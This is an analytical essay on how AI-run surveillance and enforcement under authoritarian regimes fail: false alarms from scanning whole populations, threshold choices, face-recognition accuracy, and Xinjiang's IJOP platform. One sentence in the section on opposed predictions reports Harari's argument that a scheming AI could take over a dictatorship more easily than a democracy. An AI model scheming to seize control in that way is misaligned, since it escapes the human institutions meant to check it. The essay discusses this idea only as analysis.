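# How AI-run surveillance and enforcement can fail

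## What counts as a failure, and what counts as a new one

Authoritarian governments, which citizens cannot vote out or safely criticise, have always watched the people they rule, and for most of the twentieth century they relied on informers, file clerks and policemen to do it. Since the 2010s, a number of them have handed parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that finds patterns in many past examples and applies them to new cases. China has gone furthest. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traced such software from street cameras through prosecutors' offices and courts to prisons. Iran has installed cameras that pick out women who break its dress code, and police in Moscow used the underground railway's face-recognition system to identify a lone demonstrator in 2019 (Anastasopoulos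 and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026).

AI-run surveillance and enforcement can strengthen a ruler, but they can also fail. To judge whether a failure is new, we need to know what work the machines took over and who did it before.

### Five steps, with and without machines

A control system is the people, machines and rules a regime uses to watch its population and act on what it learns. It works in five steps: collecting data, identifying people, scoring them, sending out officers or blocking content, and punishing. Wen is an imaginary bus mechanic in a Chinese city whose employer has not paid him for three months. He complains about it, then joins thirty colleagues outside the company's office. The same events can be set in 1980 and today.

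In 1980, the state learns what Wen says only if somebody hears him and passes it on. A workmate mentions the complaint to a party official at the depot, and an officer at the gathering writes down the names of the men he recognises. Today Wen complains in a post, which goes through the platform's filters before many people have read it, and cameras record the gathering whether or not anyone is watching. There is no official count of China's cameras. Ryan and colleagues say most outside estimates are in the hundreds of millions, and cite press reports from 2021 that at least 290,000 fed the "City Brain", an operations centre in Shanghai's Pudong district.

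Next the state must work out who the thirty men are. It used to rely on policemen who had worked the same streets for years and clerks with paper files, so a man from another town might go home unidentified. Now it can compare the faces on the recording with photographs it already holds. This can be very fast. In 2020 a Chinese police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Wearing a mask doesn't guarantee anonymity either. After the "White Paper" protests of 2022, when crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper against Covid lockdowns, police went to the homes of people who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer.

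The scoring step decides whether Wen is a grumbler or an organiser. In 1980 a local officer makes that judgement from what he knows of Wen, his family and the depot, while also thinking of his own career. He may be lazy or spiteful, but any mistake is his own and concerns one man. Today software can combine many indicators into a number or a category. Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, advertises a moderation system that gives users risk scores for their behaviour and penalises repeat offenders more heavily.

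In 1980, a superior reads a report, decides it warrants a response, and sends two officers to Wen's flat. Today his post can be deleted within seconds, and an alarm about the crowd can reach an operations centre while the men are still arriving. In a 2023 tender, officials in Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, asked for cameras that would monitor gatherings in real time and trigger alarms. They promised that the platform as a whole would "completely overturn the previous model of manual monitoring", but did not specify which gatherings should set off an alarm.

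In 1980, if the case went to court, the prosecutor and judge would read a paper file. In Shanghai they now have the 206 System, iFlyTek software that checks evidence, rates how dangerous a suspect is to society and can recommend a sentence. When a newer model recommends prison, Shanghai prosecutors who want probation must explain why and fill in an approval form. For Wen the difference may be small, since Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7% of defendants. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI in the courts has brought greater threats, but probably not a new type of threat. They also warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, so the AI version of Wen's story partly describes what the state would like to have.

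### Assisted and dependent

A control system is AI-dependent if it could not do its ordinary work at anything like its usual scale once the automated parts stopped or went wrong. It is AI-assisted if the automated parts save time on work that the staff could still do themselves.

Different steps can fall on different sides of this line. Prosecutors in Anhui province reportedly review some kinds of case 50% to 70% faster with their software. If it failed, they would fall behind but keep prosecuting. China's Supreme People's Court has insisted that AI will only assist judges, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* reports that the court aims to embed AI fully in the judicial process by 2030.

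Online censorship is further along. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that firms still want people with political judgement, because software copes badly with satire, coded speech and a changing party line. But the same study describes automated filters as handling a volume that humans cannot. On the definition above, that makes Chinese censorship AI-dependent already, even though it still needs human reviewers.

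### The vocabulary of error

Any system that sorts people into dangerous and harmless will make mistakes in both directions. A false positive is a harmless person, post or event that the system marks as a threat, such as Wen, if all he wants is his wages. A false negative is a real threat that the system misses. "Threat" here means whatever the regime considers a threat, so a peaceful lawyer with a following may count as one.

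Most scoring software rates people or posts on a scale, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system treats them as suspicious. Lowering the threshold lets the police catch more of their opponents but also leads them to harass more innocent people, and raising it has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the calibration dilemma.

False alarms are a worse problem when the base rate, the share of the scanned population that really is what the system is looking for, is low. Active dissidents are very rare, so when a system scans everybody to find them, even a small error rate among the many harmless people produces more false alarms than true ones. The problem largely disappears when police already have a suspect and only want to know whether he is the man on the camera. Confirming a known face is therefore much easier than searching a whole city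 for unknown enemies, though news reports tend to conflate the two. The 17-minute arrest in Hangzhou was a success at confirming a known face, so it is weak evidence that a system can find unknown enemies.

The last term is distribution shift, a change in the world that makes a model's training examples a poor guide to the data it now receives. This can happen when people invent new slang, move to another app, or leave their phones at home. When protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, a text filter built from years of forbidden phrases had nothing to match, but a policeman on the street could guess what the sheets meant.

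### Four ways to fail

A control system fails when it does not do what the ruler needs. This is not a moral judgement, so a system that jailed every dissident without error would count as a success. Failures come in four kinds.

The system can miss a real challenge. Wen is planning a citywide strike, but his score stays low because he arranges it over dinner.

An AI-run enforcement system can punish so many innocent people that it breeds resistance. One wrongful arrest doesn't count as this kind of failure, but many together may. During the pandemic, China used colour codes on people's phones to decide who could travel or enter a building. Some people were quarantined on a red code with no clear explanation and no workable appeal. In 2022, during a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Anastasopoulos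 and Lian count such episodes among the grievances that led to open protest later that year. The lockdowns also angered people, and nobody can say how much of the anger was due to the software.

An AI-run surveillance and enforcement system can lose the ability to act because of a power cut, a dead network, or too much information. If officers must check every alarm before acting on it, the alarms pile up and the system loses the speed that justified it.

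Surveillance can also misinform the ruler. Local officials alter the figures on which their promotions depend, and citizens praise what they privately detest, so the summary that reaches the capital describes a contented province. Having more data may make this worse, because a leader with a dashboard is more likely to believe he knows what is happening.

None of these is the same as the fall of a regime. In Iran, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras had failed to stop women from defying the dress code even before January 2026, when millions of people marched in all 31 provinces. The tool had failed by any reasonable standard, but the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. A government can also fall because it loses a war, runs out of money or loses its generals, even if every camera in the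 capital is working properly. China in late 2022 was an intermediate case. Police traced protesters successfully, but on 7 December the government gave up most of the restrictions they had protested against. A tool's failure is therefore poor evidence that a regime is in danger, and a regime's survival does not show that its tools worked.

### What makes a failure new

A failure is new if the human system could not produce it, or could not produce it at that size or speed.

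When frightened subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear, the failure is clearly not new. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* derives it from a political model that involves no computers. In the model, repression lowers the immediate danger to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose, so he promotes loyal people over competent ones. Incompetent advisers make bad decisions more likely, bad decisions and repression reinforce each other, and even a perfectly rational dictator ends up in an "informational bubble". If software rather than a minister delivers the flattering report, the failure is still the old one, unless the software makes the error much larger or hides it from people who would once have noticed.

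A faulty software update is clearly a new kind of failure. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Harari (2018) described it as a great strength of AI that any number of machines can be updated in a split second, which is impossible with human doctors or policemen. Mistakes can spread just as fast. If an engineer sends out a scoring model that wrongly treats a common make of phone as suspicious, every checkpoint in the country starts making the same error that night. The nearest human equivalent is a bad order from the capital, but thousands of officers have to read, interpret and carry out that order, and some of them will delay or ask whether it was intended.

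Harari also tells a story that is much harder to classify as an old or a new kind of failure. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer in the occupied West Bank posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, with the Arabic for "Good morning!". Facebook's translation software misread the letters and translated the greeting as "Hurt them". Israeli security forces suspected that he meant to run people over, arrested him, and released him once they understood the mistake. Police arrested harmless people over misheard remarks long before this software existed, and an informer with a grudge can cause such an arrest deliberately. But hardly any Arabic-speaking officer would have made this mistake, and without software the post would probably never have reached an officer, because nobody suspected the man.

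The arrest looks like an old kind of failure with a new cause. One man lost some hours or days, and people corrected the mistake. It would be a new kind of failure if the software kept making the same mistake with everyone who wrote the greeting that way, faster than any Arabic speaker could check. Harari documents one arrest and no such pattern.

The case also shows that extra "size or speed" should count only if it changes what happens next, for instance because the errors outnumber the officers available to check them, or because the harm is done before anybody can object. Computers do almost everything faster, so if speed alone were enough, almost every automated error would pass the test.

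### Two opposed predictions

The question of failure rests on a dispute about whether AI suits dictatorship at all. Harari argues that it does, because twentieth-century dictatorships gathered all information in one place but could not process it, whereas machine learning improves with more data. He thinks their old "main handicap" may therefore become their "decisive advantage". Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that data gathered under a dictatorship is bad to begin with, because officials' careers depend on it. A machine given bad data, they argued, gives bad answers, and a dictatorship has few critics to correct them.

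Neither side offered much proof. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, conceded that the joint essay had made "plausibility claims". Harari has also come to see a weakness in dictatorships, though a different one. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that they are far more exposed than democracies to a takeover by algorithms, because a scheming AI in a democracy would still have to get past courts, legislatures and the press.

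The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of data. No official has to report where Wen's phone was on Tuesday, and officials' career interests don't affect the record unless someone tampers with it. Harari's argument is strong for that sort of fact. But the state learns what Wen thinks of the government only from what he chooses to say and what officials choose to pass on, and collecting more cautious remarks doesn't make them more candid.

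## False alarms when everyone is scanned

A system that scans a whole population for enemies would raise a great many false alarms even if every record the state held were honest, because real enemies are so rare. This problem therefore doesn't depend on the dispute between Harari and his critics over bad data.

### A million people and a hundred targets

Suppose the police are looking for 100 people in a city of a million. Software scores every resident and correctly classifies 99% of the targets and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the targets, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only about 1% of the 10,098 people flagged are targets.

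Software described as "99% accurate" is right about 99% of the people being sought and 99% of everyone else. People tend to misread the figure as the share of flagged people who are actually being sought. If 100 people in a million are being sought, a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 999,900 people, or 99.99%, and would catch no one.

The share of flags that are right depends on the hit rate *h* (the share of real targets that the system flags), the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless people that it flags) and the base rate *b*:

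share of flags that are right = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the system catches nearly all the targets, about half the flags are right when the false-alarm rate *f* equals the share of targets in the population, *b*. In this city one person in 10,000 is a target, so the software must wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless people for a flagged person to be more likely a target than not. Only the false-alarm rate varies in the table, which assumes that an officer needs half a day to check each name.

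| False-alarm rate | Targets on the list | Harmless people on the list | Share of flags that are right | Officer-days to check the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 5,049 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 550 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% | 100 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian also give an example with only ten real threats in the million, where the 99% system raises about a thousand false alarms for every threat it finds.

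Cameras and message filters scan a city's residents every day. In a city of one million, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% a day produces 100 false alarms daily and 36,500 in a year. If the errors fell at random, the system would wrongly flag about 3.6% of residents at least once within the year. In practice, the same people may set it off repeatedly because of their faces or working hours, so the false alarms would affect fewer people.

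### Who checks the list

Half a day per name allows for a few phone calls, a visit and a form. If the city has 2,000 police officers, checking the longest list would occupy the whole force for two and a half days, or 51 officer-days for each real target. A government could manage that once, but if the software produced a new list every week, the checking would take half of the force's working time.

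Reviewing each entry on a screen for ten minutes would take far less time, about 210 officer-days for the whole list, but this only works if ten minutes is enough to settle the question.

The work of checking alarms grows with their number, which complicates a common claim about AI and repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor required to sustain surveillance at scale", but that reduction applies to collecting and sorting information, not to checking alarms.

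A government can avoid the expense of human review by letting the software act alone. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists "no human in the loop" among the features of modern surveillance systems. No cases then wait for review, but the 9,999 harmless people who were flagged get the travel ban or the frozen account. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice between unchecked errors and slow checks the autonomy trade-off.

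The queue can grow quickly. If 1,000 alerts arrive each day and 20 reviewers each clear 16, or 320 in total, the backlog grows by 680 a day. After 30 days it reaches 20,400, and a real target whose alert arrives that evening will wait 64 working days for review.

Managers can hire more reviewers, or they can raise the threshold for an alert until their staff can review every one. The second is common in face recognition. According to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from NIST, the US standards institute that tests such software, operators may choose a threshold to limit how many candidates reach human reviewers. In a police state, the number of reviewers, rather than the level of danger, would then determine who counts as suspicious.

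Reviewers can also clear a queue by approving whatever the software suggests, which adds delay without removing any errors. A British police inspectorate found in 2026 that some officers treated face-recognition scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries, according to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns for tighter limits on the technology. NIST warns that these scores cannot be read as probabilities of a match.

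### Is there a safe threshold?

The calibration dilemma is a broader argument that builds on this arithmetic. Its five premises need separate assessment because some are much stronger than others.

Any threshold trades missed threats against false alarms. This is hardly in dispute, and NIST's slides make the same point about face search.

Real threats are rare, so false alarms will greatly outnumber hits unless the false-alarm rate is tiny. This follows from the formula above.

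People adapt to being watched, for instance by using coded language, so last month's threshold may be wrong today.

Officials and vendors distort the information that reaches the ruler. Local offices hold back alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate their number when leaders demand vigilance. As a result, the ruler doesn't know the system's error rates and can't tell whether to raise or lower the alert threshold.

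False alarms and missed opponents both hurt the ruler. People who are wrongly punished become resentful and learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe, while missed opponents organise under a government that believes all is calm.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a ruler can only choose which weakness to expose. They predict swings between harshness and retreat, which they call threshold whiplash. "There's no perfect setting," Anastasopoulos said in *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a University of Georgia summary of the article for the public.

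The premises about rarity, adaptation and distortion show that every threshold produces errors, but a dictator doesn't need a perfect setting. Only the last premise, about the harm errors do, makes them dangerous. The 99% list has 101 harmless people for each target, so acting on the whole list makes sense to any ruler who would rather harass all 101 than miss one opponent. Many rulers might accept that ratio if acting meant putting a note in a file, but fewer would if it meant prison.

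A government can also use several thresholds at once, with quiet monitoring for a low score, a visit from an officer for a higher one and arrest for the highest. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. The article's 99% figure is illustrative and wasn't measured on any system that predicts dissent.

### Known faces and unknown plans

Good measurements do exist for a related task, face recognition, which comes in two forms. A one-to-one comparison checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller shows a passport. A one-to-many search compares one photograph with everybody in a database. The search is harder because each additional stranger in the database is another chance of a false match.

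Facial recognition has nonetheless become very accurate. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that in early 2023 the best software matched 99.88% of faces in a NIST mugshot test with 12 million people. The company behind that result, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), says it also leads NIST's latest test with 12 million mugshots, and that it has cut its identification errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The 40% is a relative reduction, and it is the vendor's own figure.

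In *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of NIST (2026) described placing a 2004 portrait of himself among those of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They could find it from later photographs taken in shadow or even in full profile. He concluded that face search will always succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the image is of decent quality and has not been manipulated. Remaining difficulties include very poor pictures, long ageing, children, injuries and twins. Tiny images are a particular danger because the software can give two strangers a high similarity score when it has only a few hundred pixels to compare.

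Street deployments give a better idea of the results police get. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* covers a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near a marked police vehicle compared passers-by with a list that included wanted people, registered sex offenders and missing persons. They scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, of which 97% were right and nine were wrong, or one false alarm per 153,000 faces. Officers made 122 arrests. The totals don't include people on the list who walked past without setting off an alert, so they give no miss rate.

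The British Transport Police had a very different result with software from the same maker, NEC. Between February and July 2026 the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations and received a single alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. One alert is too few to establish an error rate, but one false alarm in half a million faces is, if anything, better than the Australian figure, even though the only alert was wrong. The force had begun with a limited watchlist, so presumably very few people on it walked past the cameras.

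Other British counts are low too. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Eight of the ten involved Black people, though the force said the sample was too small to show a bias. Police forces compile these figures themselves. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* says the Met had not released the full evaluation behind its claim of "just one false alert" in a pilot in Croydon, south London.

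A low average false match rate can also hide large differences between groups. NIST's slides show one case in which searches for East Asian women gave false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women, and another in which the gap was at most threefold. Part of the difference comes from who is in the database, which in this test held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women. Operators normally apply one threshold to everybody, so the same setting can be strict for one group and lax for another.

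All these deployments searched for a short list of people police already wanted. A longer list would produce more false matches. Software that wrongly matches two strangers once in 100 million comparisons would wrongly match one passer-by in 20,000 against a list of 5,000 names. Against 12 million names, at the same threshold, it would wrongly match about one in nine.

Police also use face search to identify unknown people in crime-scene pictures, where a mistake can do more harm. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* recounts the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 after a search wrongly linked her to a bank fraud in Maryland. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped. A passer-by whom a street camera confuses with a wanted man can show in a minute, with an identity card,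 that he is someone else, but Williams's card could only confirm that she was the person the software had named.

Predicting dissent is even harder than matching a face to a photograph, because no existing record shows what someone will do. China's police have attempted something like this prediction in Xinjiang with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a data system that flags people for investigation.

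Suppose the police detain Wen, the unpaid bus mechanic, because software predicts that he will organise a strike. If no strike follows, they can't tell whether they prevented one or locked up a man who only wanted his wages. The false alarm looks like a success, and may well be used to train the next version of the software. So the people who run such a system can't easily measure its error rate, let alone reduce it.

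### Fear without accuracy

The calibration dilemma assumes that false alarms hurt the ruler, but a brutal regime may not mind punishing innocent people, since arbitrary fear also keeps a population quiet. In 1937 Moscow gave each Soviet region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps, and the regime outlived the terror by half a century.

The 99% system can still deter Wen from organising, even though nearly everybody else on its list is innocent. If he organises, the software has a 99% chance of flagging him, and if he stays at home, the chance is 1%, so he is far safer at home. The low base rate makes the list unreliable for the police, but it doesn't change either of Wen's chances of being flagged.

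Fear stops working this way once false alarms are so common that staying home offers little protection. If police lower the threshold until the software flags a third of all harmless people, or arrest at random to fill a quota, Wen gains much less by obeying. He may still be too frightened to act, but he has less to lose by joining others who are angry, and more people will be angry.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of the fear rests on a "panopticon bluff". Citizens censor themselves because they believe the state sees everything, and when they watch the system fail, their fear can turn into anger. They cite research on algorithm aversion, which found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This research gives their argument little support, because people can distrust an algorithm and still fear the officers it sends. In Iran, people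 came to fear the cameras much less, and the government resorted to gunfire.

A regime with enough loyal armed men can therefore avoid most of the political damage from false alarms, but the alarms still take up just as many officer-days. The regime is also no better at finding the opponents whom the software misses, and a ruler who relies on fear will hear fewer honest opinions from everyone else.

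### Testing twice

Doctors deal with rare conditions by testing again. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) notes that designers of infection tests often accept extra false positives to avoid missing contagious people, because medical staff then review each case. Police could also test again. If a second test is also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it flags 98 of the 99 real targets and only 100 of the 9,999 harmless people, so about half of the remaining names are right. A third such test would leave 97 targets and one harmless person.

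Checking each alert before acting on it is the best practical way to handle the false alarms that come from scanning everyone for rare threats, and it removes most of their effect. In Western Australia's trial, an officer checked each alert and, if it seemed right, spoke to the person.

How much a second test helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the same innocent habit, such as travelling at night, the second may clear only half of the people the first wrongly flagged. About 5,000 harmless people then stay on the list, and fewer than 2% of the flags are right. A second piece of software trained on the same police records is therefore a poor check. A neighbour who knows Wen would be a better one, though the police may no longer have such a person to ask.

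Each extra test also misses some real targets. This hardly matters when every test catches 99% of them, but two tests that each catch 70% will together catch only 49%. There is still a trade-off between false alarms and misses, but it is much better than a single threshold allows.

### What better models can change

Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" is literally true but misleading. The formula stays the same, but better software can change the numbers that go into it.

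Face recognition shows how much false-alarm rates can change. In 2017 a South Wales Police system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were right, according to The Verge Today's *South Wales police automated facial recognition false positives privacy security*. That means 7% of its alerts were right, compared with 97% in Western Australia nine years later. The crowds and watchlists differed, so the comparison is rough, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If software could predict dissent with Western Australia's false-alarm rate, the city of a million would get six or seven false alarms along with its 99 real targets, and false alarms would no longer be a problem.

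There are reasons to doubt that predicting behaviour will improve as face recognition has. A face changes slowly, whatever the police think of it, whereas people change their behaviour once they learn what attracts attention. Better software doesn't stop local officials from altering their reports. And some errors would remain even with perfect data, because a man who wants his wages and a man who is planning a strike may send the same messages on the same day. A model that reads years of someone's conversations should separate the two more often than a keyword filter does, but nobody can say how much more often without a way to count the mistakes.

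### Informers also accused the innocent

Informers also put harmless people on lists, out of spite, for a reward or to meet a deadline. No one can give their error rate in NIST's sense, because that would require testing them on a group of people already known to be innocent.

But informers could make only so many accusations. Suppose a city of a million has 1,000 informers, and each falsely accuses two people a year. Those 2,000 false accusations are a fifth of what the 99% software produces in one pass. An informer also chooses whom to report from among people he knows, so he has usually noticed something, or at least invented something that an officer can look into. The officer can ask him how he knows, and can ignore him if he has lied before. On the other hand, software doesn't accuse people out of spite, and it treats two people with the same record alike.

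Mass false accusation predates AI. The Soviet arrest quotas of 1937 produced it on an enormous scale, but that took an order from Moscow. With scoring software, one badly chosen threshold can put thousands of harmless people on a list overnight without anyone intending it.

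## Xinjiang's policing platform as evidence

The best-documented case of software putting thousands of people on lists is in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to gather data on residents and send officers the names of those it flags as suspicious. In a crackdown that escalated in 2016, the government detained an estimated one million Uyghurs in "political education" camps, according to Human Rights Watch's statement *China* (2026). Officials found many of them through IJOP. Leaks of some of the platform's code and results are better evidence of how officials treat an automated flag than of whether AI can predict dissent.

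### From a meter reading to a camp

The idea goes back to riots in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in July 2009. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) article, draws on interviews with three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. They said officials blamed the police for failing to identify separatists and extremists beforehand, and set out to link the separate databases of banks, railways and phone companies.

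In 2016 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract for a program to flag unusual behaviour and predict terrorism. A CETC subsidiary supplied the IJOP, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Kang traced the software behind the platform to Landasoft, a Shanghai company that had copied IBM's police-analysis program i2. IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. The AP obtained more than 20,000 leaked Landasoft emails and a database from an intermediary who declined to be named, according to Tribune242's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*. Landasoft presumably provided one part of CETC's system, but nobody has published a clear account of each company's role.

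The platform collects some of its data automatically. Cameras and checkpoints record faces, identity cards and number plates, and "wifi sniffers" log the identifying codes of nearby phones. Petrol stations require drivers to swipe an identity card. Officials type in the rest, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation, during home visits and street checks.

If a household uses more electricity than usual, the platform sends local officials an alert with the dates and the meter reading, and one of them visits the house. The official uses a phone app to select an explanation, such as new appliances, building work, or tools with "no reasonable domestic use", and decides whether the police should investigate further.

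At a checkpoint the process is quicker. When equipment matches a traveller's card, face or phone to a name on the list, the app's code provides for collecting information, holding the person for interrogation, or arresting them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after police released him from a detention centre. Police advised him to keep away from public places. After another alarm, he stayed at home for weeks.

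After the platform flagged someone, officials considered the person's "general performance" and other information, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020). Police and other administrators then decided whether to send the person to a camp, apparently without any prosecutor or court. Formally, then, people made every decision to detain.

### What leaked code can prove

Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 copy of the police app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers recreated many of the screens an officer would see, and where a screen wouldn't load they read its source code. This showed them what officers had to ask and record. But they had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so the central program that sent out the alerts remained "largely a black box".

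The code listed 36 types of person for special attention. It also labelled 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship. Officers had to investigate people who had stayed abroad "for too long", whose phones had gone "off-grid", or who drove a car registered to somebody else. Avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours also counted as suspicious. The app even instructed officers to investigate the relatives of people who had acquired a new phone number.

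The app contained code from Face++, a face-recognition product of the Chinese company Megvii, for use when officers logged in. This appeared to tie a well-known AI company to the crackdown. In the corrected version of its report, Human Rights Watch states that it has independently confirmed the code to be inoperable and that Megvii denies any relationship with the IJOP. Programmers often leave unused components in their software, so a company's name in leaked code is poor evidence that the company worked on the system or that anyone ever ran its product.

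The evidence about who developed the app is much stronger. Human Rights Watch found a copyright notice naming Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company, which CETC then owned. It also matched the app's digital certificate, the electronic signature a developer uses to publish software, to that of another app the company had officially released.

The menus warrant the same caution as the Megvii code. They include an option to arrest someone immediately, which shows that the designers provided for such arrests, but only records of what officers did can show how often they used the option.

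### Rules that somebody wrote

Whether the IJOP is evidence about AI depends on how it flags people. A machine-learning system would learn from past cases which combinations of behaviour tend to come before a threat. With an if-then rule, officials decide in advance what is suspicious, and the computer finds everyone who fits.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP appeared to run on if-then rules. For example, the platform tells an officer to investigate if the person buying petrol isn't the car's registered owner. The Landasoft leak supports this conclusion. The software attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad", and administrators then questioned people and worked out risk scores. Kang describes 100-point checklists that deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

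Others have described the platform as far more advanced. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that it was a "machine-learning, artificial intelligence, command and control" platform that replaces human judgement. He may be right about the central program, which outsiders haven't seen, but he offered no technical evidence. The app's code contains the actual rules, so it and the Landasoft leak are the better guide, at least for 2017 and 2018.

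Machine learning was probably used mainly to recognise faces and number plates. A former Xinjiang police officer told Kang that cameras often misidentified people, which he discovered when he checked their identity cards.

The IJOP is therefore weak evidence of how well a trained model would predict dissent. It is better evidence of what happens after a flag, because an officer who receives a name on a phone can't see whether a rule or a model produced it. Rules also raise many false alarms when used to screen a large population for rare threats, as any method of selection would.

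### One week in June 2017

The most complete figures come from the China Cables, a set of secret Chinese documents that ICIJ published in November 2019. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication". Mulvenon, who checked them for ICIJ, found that they followed the templates of classified Chinese documents exactly. One of the cables, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week, the platform sent local officials the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

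| What happened to them | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

The last row is the difference between the total and the sum of the four outcomes. The English translation contains some errors. For instance, its flagged figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, which is 200 too many. But the figures for Kashgar, which had two-thirds of the names, add up exactly.

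Officials detained 16,389 people, or 67% of those flagged. The share rises to 87% if we leave out the 5,508 people they couldn't detain. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that almost everyone the system identified was deemed worthy of detention, which is a fair description of the people officials reached. They put most of the others under surveillance, and the bulletin doesn't record anyone as cleared. Even if officials cleared all 419 people without a stated outcome, that would be about 2% of those they reached.

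The 67% and 87% figures measure how reliably officers acted on a flag, not how often the platform was right. Western Australia's 97% for face recognition meant that the person in the street was the person on the list, which an officer could check. In Xinjiang there was no comparable check on whether someone was dangerous. If the platform had sent out 24,412 names from a telephone directory with the same orders, officers might well have detained a similar share.

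The complaints in the bulletin support this. Local officials reported six problems in checking the names. Some people had moved away, some had phones registered under other names, and some were using borrowed papers. Others had died, but someone else was still using their documents. Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle", and some people couldn't be identified at all. The officials did not report that any flagged person had turned out to be harmless.

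Their superiors responded by declaring the people who were hardest to check "risks within risks". A missing record thus made a person more suspicious, although it might have been the platform's mistake. According to the bulletin, a public official could settle the matter with his employer and sign a guarantee if the rules showed no problem with him, but the bulletin describes no similar way out for farmers.

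### Reasons for detaining two thousand people

A second leak gives officials' reasons for detaining particular people. In 2020 Radio Free Asia passed Human Rights Watch a spreadsheet from late 2018 naming more than 2,000 people detained in part of Aksu prefecture, most of them apparently after IJOP flagged them. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Human Rights Watch called a foreign number in the file and reached the sister of a detainee it calls Ms T. According to the list, the platform had flagged Ms T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from that number in March 2017, and the entry gave their length in seconds.

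Other people were on the list for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones, or being "untrustworthy" and born after 1980. Officials had detained one woman for a trip to Kashgar and one night in Hotan, both in 2013. Accusations this petty have been made before, but few informers would remember a neighbour's night away five years later, so this depth of record is new.

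About 10% of the entries listed terrorism or extremism as the reason. About one in five of these, or about 2% of the whole list, concerned people who had downloaded or shared forbidden material themselves. Most of the rest concerned relatives of such people, or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The authorities did not accuse anyone in this group of committing or planning violence.

That is a dismal result as a test of the platform's ability to find future attackers. But the list contains only people who were detained, so it can't show how many flagged people officials let go. The authorities were also looking for more than attackers. If the regime regards wearing a veil as a threat, a rule that flags women in veils can produce a false positive only through mistaken identity or a software fault.

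According to Kang, Landasoft emails show engineers rushing to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people rated high-risk could be released. That one bug affected far more people than an informer's lie, which could put one family in danger.

### Arrest quotas and tired officials

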